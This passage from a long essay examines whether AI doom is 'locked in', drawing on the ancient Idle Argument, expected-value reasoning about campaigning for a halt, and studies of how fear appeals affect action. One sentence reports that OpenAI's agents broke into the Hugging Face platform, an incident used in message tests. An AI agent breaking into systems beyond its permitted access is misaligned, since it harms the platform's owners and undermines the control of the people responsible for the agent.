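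He added that nobody stops at one convenient assumption. Suppose a plan works only if a rival company gives up, a technical trick succeeds and the public stays calm, and each has a 20% chance. If the three are independent, someone who assumes all of them is planning for a world with a probability of 0.8%, and may do real damage in the other 99.2% of cases. He wrote that even if a sound argument existed for staking everything on an unlikely assumption, people could do it only once.

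Parts of his answer are weaker. He claimed that a plan that seems to have a 40% chance of working in an unfamiliar field has no chance in practice. He gave no evidence for this claim, and if it applied to every plan, it would rule out a treaty too. He also wrote, "My ethics aren't for sale at the price point of failure," which leaves open whether someone should commit a terrible act if they think it would succeed.

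A better answer to that person is that killing people is wrong, and people who feel certain they have found an exception are very often mistaken. Yudkowsky made a similar argument against lying to raise money or keep people calm. If good people lied, he wrote, nobody could rely on their word, and they could no longer cooperate when an opportunity came. Violence would destroy that trust even faster than lying would.

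The second accusation is harder to dismiss. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who wrote *The AI Doomers' Playbook*, says in Fortune's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026) that apocalyptic talk can radicalize young, anxious followers even if nobody calls for violence. Abrams (2026) argues for toning down such talk in *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence*. In 2022, Yudkowsky considered whether plain speaking might drive fools to desperation. He answered that years of trying not to panic people hadn't helped, and that humanity was more likely to survive if people could discuss the danger openly.

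He was accepting a risk to other people, which is uncomfortable, but staying silent about a real danger would also put people at risk. We can't tell from one attack how much the forecasts contributed, and Fortune notes that a much broader hostility to AI has been building. Platformer adds that when Altman asked people to "de-escalate the rhetoric", he and his fellow chief executives had spent a decade describing AI in existential terms. People who give frightening odds can at least say what lawful action they want.

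Some critics extend the charge to Yudkowsky's TIME article because of its line about airstrikes on rogue data centres. The engineer John Alioto argued on Liron Shapira's podcast that the line was violent rhetoric. Shapira replied that he believes the danger is urgent but is not calling for lawless violence. *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* opens by observing that even taxes ultimately rest on the threat of force, but it distinguishes between two "shapes of violence". Under a treaty, governments know the rules in advance and can avoid a strike by obeying them, whereas the victim of a firebomb has no such choice. The distinction is real, though a lawful airstrike can also kill people and might hit a country that never signed the treaty.

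### What a believer in lock-in has to show

The claim that doom is locked in means that no person, state or coalition could prevent it, so a single workable remedy would refute it. Someone who puts doom at 99% only has to think that remedies will probably fail or go unused, while someone trying to establish lock-in has to show that every remedy fails or is out of reach.

Suppose there are ten possible remedies, and someone is 95% sure of each that it would fail. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail is only about 60%. To be 95% sure that nothing on the list would work, they would have to be about 99.5% sure about each item. They would also have to consider remedies in combination, and ten remedies can be combined in 1,023 ways. For example, a halt and alignment research might each fail alone, but could succeed together if people used the halt to study alignment.

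Remedies may also fail for a shared reason, which would make it much easier to show that doom is locked in. If a hostile superintelligence were already running on computers all over the world and nobody could switch it off, a treaty, a slower race and better training methods would all fail. People who think doom is locked in need a reason that general, not just a list of disappointing proposals.

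We can justify a universal negative without checking every case. For example, well-tested laws of physics rule out all perpetual motion machines. But there are no such laws about what AI researchers can discover or what governments can agree to. Someone who finds the arguments for lock-in persuasive might coherently give them a 90% chance of being right, but that leaves a 10% chance that something would help.

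The more modest claim that there is nothing *I* can do needs much less proof. Boaz Barak, who works on alignment at OpenAI, starts from a similar claim in *You will be OK*, an essay for worried young people. He writes that if some chance of doom is beyond a person's control, that person should concentrate on the other possibilities and not worry constantly about the part they can't control. He compares this to Americans and Russians getting on with their lives during the Cold War. Barak still thinks governments and companies should prepare for the worst, so he is advising individuals on how to live, not claiming that humanity is powerless.

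### The Idle Argument

People sometimes reach fatalism without examining any remedies. They reason that if AI is going to kill us, a treaty won't save us, and if it isn't, we don't need one.

This is an ancient argument about doctors. Cicero, in *de Fato*, a work on fate that he wrote in 44 BC, describes it as the "inactive" argument, and philosophers now usually call it the Idle Argument or the Lazy Argument. It goes like this:

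1. If it is fated that you will recover from this illness, you will recover whether or not you call a doctor.
2. If it is fated that you will not recover, you will not recover whether or not you call a doctor.
3. One or the other is fated.
4. So it is pointless to call a doctor.

Cicero remarked that anyone who accepted this argument would do nothing all their life. He also noticed that it doesn't depend on the word "fate", because the argument is no better or worse if it has simply always been true that you will recover.

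The best-known reply comes from the Stoic philosopher Chrysippus, who lived from about 280 to 207 BC, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chrysippus*. He believed that everything happens by fate, but he rejected the words "whether or not". If Laius is fated to father Oedipus, it doesn't follow that he will do so whether or not he sleeps with a woman. If Milo is fated to wrestle at the Olympic games, he still needs an opponent. Chrysippus called such events "confatal", meaning fated together with the things they depend on. If you are fated to recover because a doctor treats you, then you are also fated to call the doctor.

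The Idle Argument therefore depends on confusing "you will recover" with "you would recover whatever you did", and the argument about the treaty depends on the same mistake. Perhaps the laws of physics determined long ago that humanity will survive AI. In that case, humanity may survive because campaigners persuade governments to sign a treaty. If humanity is instead going to die, that may be because nobody made the effort. Someone who believes the whole future is fixed can still think that effort makes a difference, because effort is part of how that future comes about.

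Chrysippus's reply doesn't refute every claim that doom is locked in. He accepted that some events are fated simply, such as Socrates dying on a particular day whatever he did. Someone who believes in lock-in can say that human extinction is like that, but they then need evidence about AI and politics, because the idea of a fixed future no longer supports their claim. The example is also odd, because Socrates died by drinking poison after an Athenian jury condemned him, and what he said at his trial presumably affected the verdict. Events that would happen whatever anyone did are probably rarer than they seem.

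Critics have complained since antiquity that the reply leaves people without freedom. Cicero reports that Carneades, a later head of Plato's Academy, argued that if earlier causes determine everything, nothing is in our power, but some things clearly are, so fate can't determine everything. Classical Wisdom's *Fate and Free Will* quotes the modern scholar Keith Seddon, who objects that if earlier events caused you to call the doctor, it is hard to see how you exercised free will.

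That is a serious problem for anyone who wants to praise the patient for calling. But it doesn't support the Idle Argument, because the medicine works just as well if the patient didn't freely choose to take it. Likewise, a treaty that reduced the danger would do so whether or not the presidents who signed it had free will.

(No complete work by Chrysippus survives. Ferreira (2012) discusses the three ancient sources for the reply, which are Cicero, the Christian writer Origen, and Diogenianus, whose account survives in a book by Eusebius. They differ in detail, so Chrysippus's own version may have been subtler than Cicero's short summary.)

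### What someone who accepts lock-in can still do

A person who decides that doom is locked in still has choices. They can comfort frightened people, settle old quarrels, decide whether to have children, and enjoy the years left. They still have the ordinary reasons not to lie to people or hurt them.

People who believe doom is locked in may even support a halt, because it might postpone doom without preventing it. Each year of delay would give about eight billion people another year. If people have an average of 40 years of ordinary life left, as Bostrom assumes, a ten-year delay before certain extinction would give the average person nearly nine more years, allowing for those who would die of something else first. Someone who accepted lock-in could campaign for MIRI's treaty for that reason alone.

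They can also try to influence what comes afterwards, if they think anything will. Musk is mostly resigned to humans losing control of AI, but he still hopes to choose its values. A person who expected everyone to die might still care whether the machines that replaced us were cruel or kept any record of human history.

People who believe doom is locked in may still try to prevent it, without expecting to succeed. People happily play survival games in which enemies keep coming until the player loses, and try hard to last longer than they did before. Such effort can be worthwhile for its own sake, but it gives nobody else a reason to join in, and it would be dishonest to recruit campaigners without telling them that one thinks the cause is hopeless.

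### Is it worth acting anyway?

Most people who believe in lock-in presumably have some doubt about it, and they can use that doubt to argue for trying to prevent doom after all. Suppose someone is 90% sure that doom is locked in, and thinks that otherwise Ana is right that a halt would lower the probability of doom by 77 points. Suppose also that, if doom isn't locked in, a campaign would raise the chance of a halt by ten points. The campaign then lowers the overall probability of doom by

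0.1 × 0.1 × 0.77 = 0.0077

or 0.77 percentage points. That is about 62 million lives in expectation, from a campaign that this person thinks is 90% likely to be futile. The table shows what happens as the doubt shrinks.

| Confidence that doom is locked in | Fall in p(doom), in percentage points | Lives saved in expectation |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.7 | 616 million |
| 90% | 0.77 | 62 million |
| 99% | 0.077 | 6 million |
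| 99.99% | 0.00077 | 62,000 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 |

This reasoning gives the hopeful case only the 10% weight the person thinks it deserves, so it differs from the convenient assumption Yudkowsky warned against, though the two may look similar. Someone who assumed the hopeful case was true would value the campaign ten times as highly, and might then spend money or take risks that only the higher value could justify.

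One objection is that campaigning requires sacrifices whether or not doom is locked in. If ten million people share the work equally, each saves about six lives on average but raises their own chance of survival by less than one in a billion. So the argument works only for people who care about strangers. The calculation shows that the campaign is worthwhile, but not that everyone must join it. A mother who is 90% sure that these are her family's last years might reasonably prefer to spend them with her children.

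Bostrom lists several ways the campaign could also do harm, even if no pause results. If warnings go unheeded and no catastrophe follows, people may stop listening to later ones. Alarm could intensify the race between countries, or lead AI companies to close ranks and push safety researchers aside. These harms would matter for survival only if doom was not locked in, so the 90% chance of lock-in reduces the expected harms and benefits by the same proportion. Someone who thinks the campaign would do more harm than good should oppose it however likely they think lock-in is.

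A deeper objection is that the same reasoning can justify almost anything once the stakes are large enough. Suppose someone thinks there is only a one-in-a-billion chance that doom is not locked in. If they count only the eight billion people alive today, the campaign would save less than one life in expectation. If they also count a quadrillion possible future people, it would save 77,000, and they could always raise the figure by imagining more people. A stranger could use the same reasoning to demand all your savings, by describing a disaster so vast that even a minuscule chance of preventing it seemed worth the money.

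Nobody has found a generally accepted rule for when a chance is too small to act on. A practical test is whether something else has a better chance of doing as much good. When the chance is one in a billion, something else usually does. The campaign in the example has a much better chance, about one in 130, of preventing human extinction, and governments routinely prepare for less likely disasters. Each campaigner's share of that chance is tiny, but so is each voter's share in deciding an election.

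The source of the doubt also matters. If someone has studied the case for lock-in, found that several of its steps rest on guesses about politics, and put the chance that it fails at 10%, they have a reason to act on that 10%. A one-in-a-billion doubt that remains only because nothing is ever certain gives a person hardly any reason to act.

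## Does being told that doom is likely make people give up?

Some people accept MIRI's forecast but object to its bluntness. They worry that listeners who hear "95%" will react as if they had heard "hopeless". If so, the difference between Ana and Ben would matter little in practice, because Ana's honest 93% would discourage people as much as Ben's.

Nobody seems to have tested this by giving some people a high probability of doom and others a low one, then comparing what they do. The closest experiments, on AI, health and climate, give little sign that fear alone makes people give up. They suggest that believing that nothing can be done is more harmful.

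### Experiments on AI messages

The best evidence for the worry comes from research on forecasts about jobs. Granulo, Raff and Fuchs (2026), in *Perceiving AI as labor replacing reduces democratic legitimacy*, ran nationally representative experiments with 1,202 people in the United Kingdom and 1,200 in the United States. They described AI to some participants as replacing human labour and to others as creating work for people. Those told that AI replaces labour trusted democracy less and were less willing to engage politically with future AI developments.

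A gloomy forecast can make people less inclined to try to influence what happens. But the comparison was between bad news and good news, so the good news may account for part of the gap. Granulo, quoted in LMU's *Perception of AI influences attitudes toward democracy*, suggests telling people that AI's future "is not predetermined, but can be shaped through democratic choices".

Alarming dates seem to have less effect. Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang gave people forecasts that transformative AI would arrive as early as 2026 or as late as 2060. Earlier dates made workers slightly more worried but did not significantly change their views on government safety nets, according to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025).

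In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) asked 1,063 Americans which messages about AI risk would make them most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs and children did best, and messages about existential risk did worst overall, though people aged 18 to 24 ranked that theme fourth of the six.

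That is a good reason for a campaigner who can run only one advertisement to choose another subject, but it doesn't show that extinction messages discourage anyone. A person moved by all 18 messages would still have had to rank some last, and there was no control group that saw no message.

Trippenbach and colleagues explain the result with three ideas from psychology. People avoid reminders of their own death, they underestimate exponential growth, and they find it hard to engage with dangers unlike anything they have experienced. The researchers concede that they have no direct experimental evidence of these effects for AI, but they expect most people to dismiss a message like "if anyone builds it, everyone dies". Dismissing the message as science fiction is different from believing it and giving up.

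Disbelief may be easier to change than despair. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes how the research firm Engagious played messages about AI risk to groups of conservative and liberal Americans in July and August 2026 and recorded their reactions. The first round cited warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei, which liberals found fairly convincing but conservatives did not. The second round replaced the warnings with an account of how OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. Most participants hadn't heard of the incident, many were horrified, and the catastrophic risks no longer sounded like fearmongering.

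The firm changed other parts of the script too and gave no sample sizes, so this result is only suggestive. The script also proposed remedies, such as a "kill switch" and mandatory incident reports, so the result is weak evidence of how people respond to fear without a remedy. Participants supported the proposed policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Most of the doubts Engagious recorded were about whether rules would work. Some liberals expected companies to flout them, and some conservative men feared that nothing would bind China, though most of those men supported a binding international agreement.

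An earlier experiment, run for a master's dissertation at Oxford, did test a frightening message that offered no remedy. The student randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to one of three groups that each read a different article about AI catastrophe. One article covered only the dangers, another stressed promising ways to reduce them, and the third moved from fear to hope. Of those who read only about the dangers, 9% gave the risk the highest possible rating, compared with 2% of the control group.

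Members of that group were somewhat more likely than the control group to say they would look for information and talk to others about AI risk, and they showed the strongest support for a six-month pause. If fear led to despair, they should have wanted to do less. All three articles raised support for regulation by similar amounts, and people who thought regulation would work supported it more. Participants only stated what they intended to do, and the articles described a catastrophe that could happen, not one that almost certainly would.

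Kestin and Soares surveyed people at Soares's Harvard talk, which had a much grimmer message. The share who strongly agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority rose from 73% to 85%. People who had given up on reducing it would presumably have become less likely to agree. But agreeing with a statement takes no effort, and people who have just heard a speaker may feel pressure to agree with him. The median estimate of the danger also jumped 20 points, but people chose from seven ranges, and the average, calculated from the middle of each range, rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%.

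*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) examines whether stories about extinction make people care less about present harms such as bias and misinformation, and finds that they don't. The study had 10,800 participants, according to a post by Hoes quoted in *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*. This is mild evidence against the idea that apocalyptic stories make people indifferent to AI in general. It doesn't show whether people who hear such stories still think extinction can be prevented.

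### Fear works better with something to do

Health researchers have studied frightening messages for decades. One influential theory, proposed by the communication researcher Kim Witte in 1992, holds that people judge how bad a threat is and whether anything can be done about it. If the threat seems small, they ignore the message. If it seems serious and they see a remedy they can use, they try to reduce the danger. If they see no remedy, they try to reduce their fear instead, for example by avoiding the subject or denying the threat.

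The theory predicts that people's response to a forecast depends less on the probability it gives than on what else they are told. In 2015, Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues pooled many experiments on fear appeals and found that frightening messages generally changed attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the intended direction. The messages worked better when they also told people what they could do.

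*Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* describes a long dispute over whether fear appeals work. Opponents argue that such messages provoke defensive reactions and succeed only in rare cases. There is least evidence on whether they change behaviour. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a review of 54 articles, found that fear generally improved attitudes and intentions, but only one of the studies measured behaviour. In that study, people who saw a frightening flipchart about tetanus were no more likely to get vaccinated than people who saw one without the fear appeal.

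Another problem with applying this research to AI is that people frightened of superintelligence depend on governments to protect them. Someone frightened of tetanus can get a vaccine, which will protect her whatever her neighbours do.

| What the listener has to believe | Tetanus | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| The remedy works | The vaccine prevents the disease | A halt would greatly lower the danger |
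| I can do my part | I can go to the clinic | I can write to a legislator or join a protest |
| Others will do theirs | The clinic will have the vaccine | Governments will sign a treaty and keep it |

Ana would strengthen a listener's first belief, because she thinks a halt would probably work, but weaken the third, because she gives a halt a 5% chance of happening. Ben would weaken all three. If Witte's theory is right, Ana's message should discourage people less than Ben's, even though both put the chance of doom at 93%. It should still discourage them more than a message from someone who expected governments to act. We can't estimate how much more from the health experiments, because the remedies in them rarely depend on a treaty.

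### What climate research adds

Climate change is a closer comparison, because nobody can stop it alone and many people doubt that governments will. Undark's *The Upside of Climate Pessimism* (2024) describes research on Americans who accepted that the climate was changing. The researchers separated "constructive doubt", such as thinking that most people are unwilling to act, from "fatalistic doubt", such as thinking that humans can't affect the climate because nobody can fight Mother Nature. Ana has the first kind of doubt about AI, and Ben has something like the second.

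The results support treating constructive and fatalistic doubt separately. In a 2013 survey of 1,310 people, the two were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.08. In a model that included both doubts and two kinds of hope, people with more constructive doubt were slightly more willing to take political action, such as signing a petition or contacting an official (coefficient 0.09), while people with more fatalistic doubt were considerably less willing (−0.29). The most willing people tended to combine constructive doubt with hope that humanity would rise to the occasion.

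In an earlier survey that year, people gave their reasons for doubt in their own words. A quarter of those who answered said people cared too little or had other priorities, and only 6% said it was too late. Climate fatalism may have grown since, but most doubters then were much more like Ana than Ben.

These surveys can't show what causes what. Constructive doubt may encourage action, or activists may notice how little everyone else is doing. The fatalistic questions also combined the belief that it is too late with the belief that nature controls the climate, and people who think nature is in control may see no human-made problem to solve. Someone who believes AI doom is locked in thinks people created the danger and can no longer prevent it, which could affect behaviour differently.

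Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, randomly assigned 59,440 people in 63 countries to one of 11 interventions or to a control group that read a literary passage. One intervention, of the kind people call "doom and gloom", aimed to make participants feel negative emotions about climate change. The researchers then measured belief in climate change, support for climate policies, willingness to share climate information on social media, and effort on a tedious number-spotting task. Participants could complete up to eight pages of the task, and the researchers paid to plant a tree for each page completed.

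The gloomy message raised sharing by 12.1%, more than any other intervention, but it appeared to reduce tree planting. Gloom may not be the reason, because three other interventions also appeared to reduce planting, including an invitation to work together and a letter to someone in a future generation, neither of which is especially gloomy. All four took longer than the rest, so participants may have run short of time or patience. When Vlasceanu and colleagues adjusted for time, some negative effects remained and five interventions appeared to increase planting, but the gloomy message was not one of those five.

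For AI, the result on policy support may matter more than the result on trees, because halting AI development depends much more on public support than on millions of people doing tedious work. None of the interventions noticeably reduced support for climate policies. Still, a campaign needs some people who will work hard for years, and nothing in this experiment suggests that gloomy messages help recruit them.

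Efforts to limit climate change can also partly succeed in a way that efforts to prevent extinction can't. Someone who thinks the world will miss its target can still work to prevent another tenth of a degree of warming. A campaigner who fails to prevent extinction has at most delayed it, so a pessimistic forecast could discourage people working on AI risk more than those working on climate.

An experiment in *Wired to fail?* (2026) comes closer to testing fatalism itself. A popular explanation for climate inaction is that evolution left humans unable to respond to distant, abstract threats. The researchers suspect that hearing this makes inaction seem natural and unavoidable. They give one group a text that makes this argument, another a text about successful climate campaigns, and a third an unrelated text, and then measure fatalism.

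Trippenbach and colleagues give nearly the same explanation when they write that much of the population "may be constitutionally incapable" of engaging with extinction risk. If the suspicion behind the climate experiment is correct, critics of gloomy messages could also be spreading some fatalism.

### Treating catastrophe as certain

Two philosophers argued instead that warnings of catastrophe are not certain enough. One of them, Günther Anders, a German who wrote about nuclear weapons, retold the story of Noah. In his version, Noah is tired of warning people who ignore him, so he puts on mourning clothes and tells his neighbours that he is mourning them because they will die tomorrow. That evening a carpenter comes to help him build the ark, so that his prediction will turn out to be false.

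In his 2002 book *Pour un catastrophisme éclairé*, the French philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy set out a theory he called "enlightened doomsaying". He argued that people often know a catastrophe is coming but don't believe it, and that they carry on as before as long as they see it as only one possibility among several. He thought they should instead treat it as a fixed part of the future, so that fear drives them to prevent it.

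If people prevent the catastrophe, it was never part of the future, a difficulty Dupuy himself discussed. The biblical prophet Jonah had this problem when he announced that Nineveh would be destroyed, because the people repented and God spared the city.

A little algebra shows how serious the problem is. Let *q* be the probability of doom that a prophet announces, and suppose that the more alarming the announcement, the more people do about it. After they have heard it, the real probability is

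r(*q*) = 0.9 − 0.6*q*

These numbers are invented. If the prophet announces 100%, people work so hard that the danger falls to 30%, which makes the warning useful but false. An announcement stays accurate after people react to it only if *q* equals r(*q*), which happens at about 56%.

A public claim that the probability of doom is 100% is accurate only if doom is still certain after people hear the claim, either because nothing they do makes a difference or because they hear it and give up. So anyone who sincerely announces certain doom in order to prevent it is relying on the announcement being wrong.

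Dupuy's answer was, roughly, that people should treat the catastrophe as their fate but allow that some accident might prevent it. This removes the flat contradiction but replaces certainty with a very high probability, like Yudkowsky's 99.5%. The same arithmetic applies to such a probability. If a warning of 99% cuts the danger to about 30%, then 99% was also far too high.

A conditional forecast can remain correct even if people act on it. Ana can say that doom is 97% likely without a halt, and she will still have been right if her warning frightens governments into one. Noah could likewise have said that everyone without an ark would drown. Dupuy might reply that people ignore conditional warnings, and he may be right about some people. But Engagious's participants took the danger more seriously after hearing about a real incident, without being told that extinction was certain.

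Anders's story also works without certainty. Noah makes his neighbours imagine the flood as if it had already happened, but he doesn't persuade them that nothing can prevent it. The carpenter brings his tools, so he obviously believes that something can.

### Why MIRI speaks bluntly

MIRI's reasons for talking about extinction are more practical. Some allies had advised MIRI to talk about job losses or terrorists using chatbots instead. Soares's *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, an online supplement to the book he wrote with Yudkowsky, gives four reasons for refusing.

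Their first reason is honesty. People who argue from concerns they consider secondary tend to make arguments that don't quite fit together, and listeners notice. Their second is that bluntness works better than its critics expect. Soares describes dinners where people "concerned about AI" brought up terrorism, and a sitting elected official replied that he was more worried about AI that improves itself, becomes superintelligent and wipes everyone out, perhaps within three years. Their other two reasons are that solutions to smaller problems won't stop superintelligence, and that there may not be time to introduce the public to the subject gradually.

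The argument from honesty is strong and doesn't depend on any experiment. The evidence that bluntness works is weaker, because officials who have dinner with Soares are probably more open to his views than most officials are. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* points out that both sides of this dispute think the message they sincerely believe is also better public relations. Moderates think a cautious tone keeps them on good terms with companies, universities and governments, while MIRI thinks the public is tired of cautious language and might respond to a clear case.

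Trippenbach and colleagues disagree with MIRI most directly about whether to campaign on smaller problems first. They want campaigners to start with children and jobs, then use the public's anger to win independent audits, safety tests and liability rules that would also help against catastrophe. They admit that such campaigns could stall at shallow measures such as age limits on chatbots. Soares concedes that the issues overlap somewhat, but thinks the world is very unlikely to stumble into an adequate response to superintelligence without discussing it.

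For MIRI's purposes he seems to be right. An audit might catch a dangerous model, but it wouldn't cap training runs or put inspectors in Chinese data centres. For someone who wants safer companies rather than a halt, the indirect route looks much better. The two approaches can be combined. Engagious's most successful message began with jobs and harm to children, moved to the Hugging Face break-in and then catastrophe, and ended with specific laws.

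Ladish complained about "dying with dignity" because he thought MIRI's tone makes people give up, and none of MIRI's four reasons addresses this complaint. But Ana can be honest without opening with her 5% chance of a halt, and MIRI's book advises officials to signal that they are open to a treaty, and everyone else to talk to people they know, protest and vote. That advice gives readers a part to play, though a small one compared with the danger.

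Even if bluntness discourages some people, it could still produce more action overall by convincing more people that the danger is serious. Suppose a mild warning convinces 200 out of 1,000 listeners, and 8% of those write to a legislator, producing 16 letters. If a blunt warning left only 4% of the people it convinced willing to write, it would produce the same number of letters by convincing 400 people, and more if it convinced more than 400. Nobody has measured how a forecast of 95% affects either the number of people convinced or the share of them who act.
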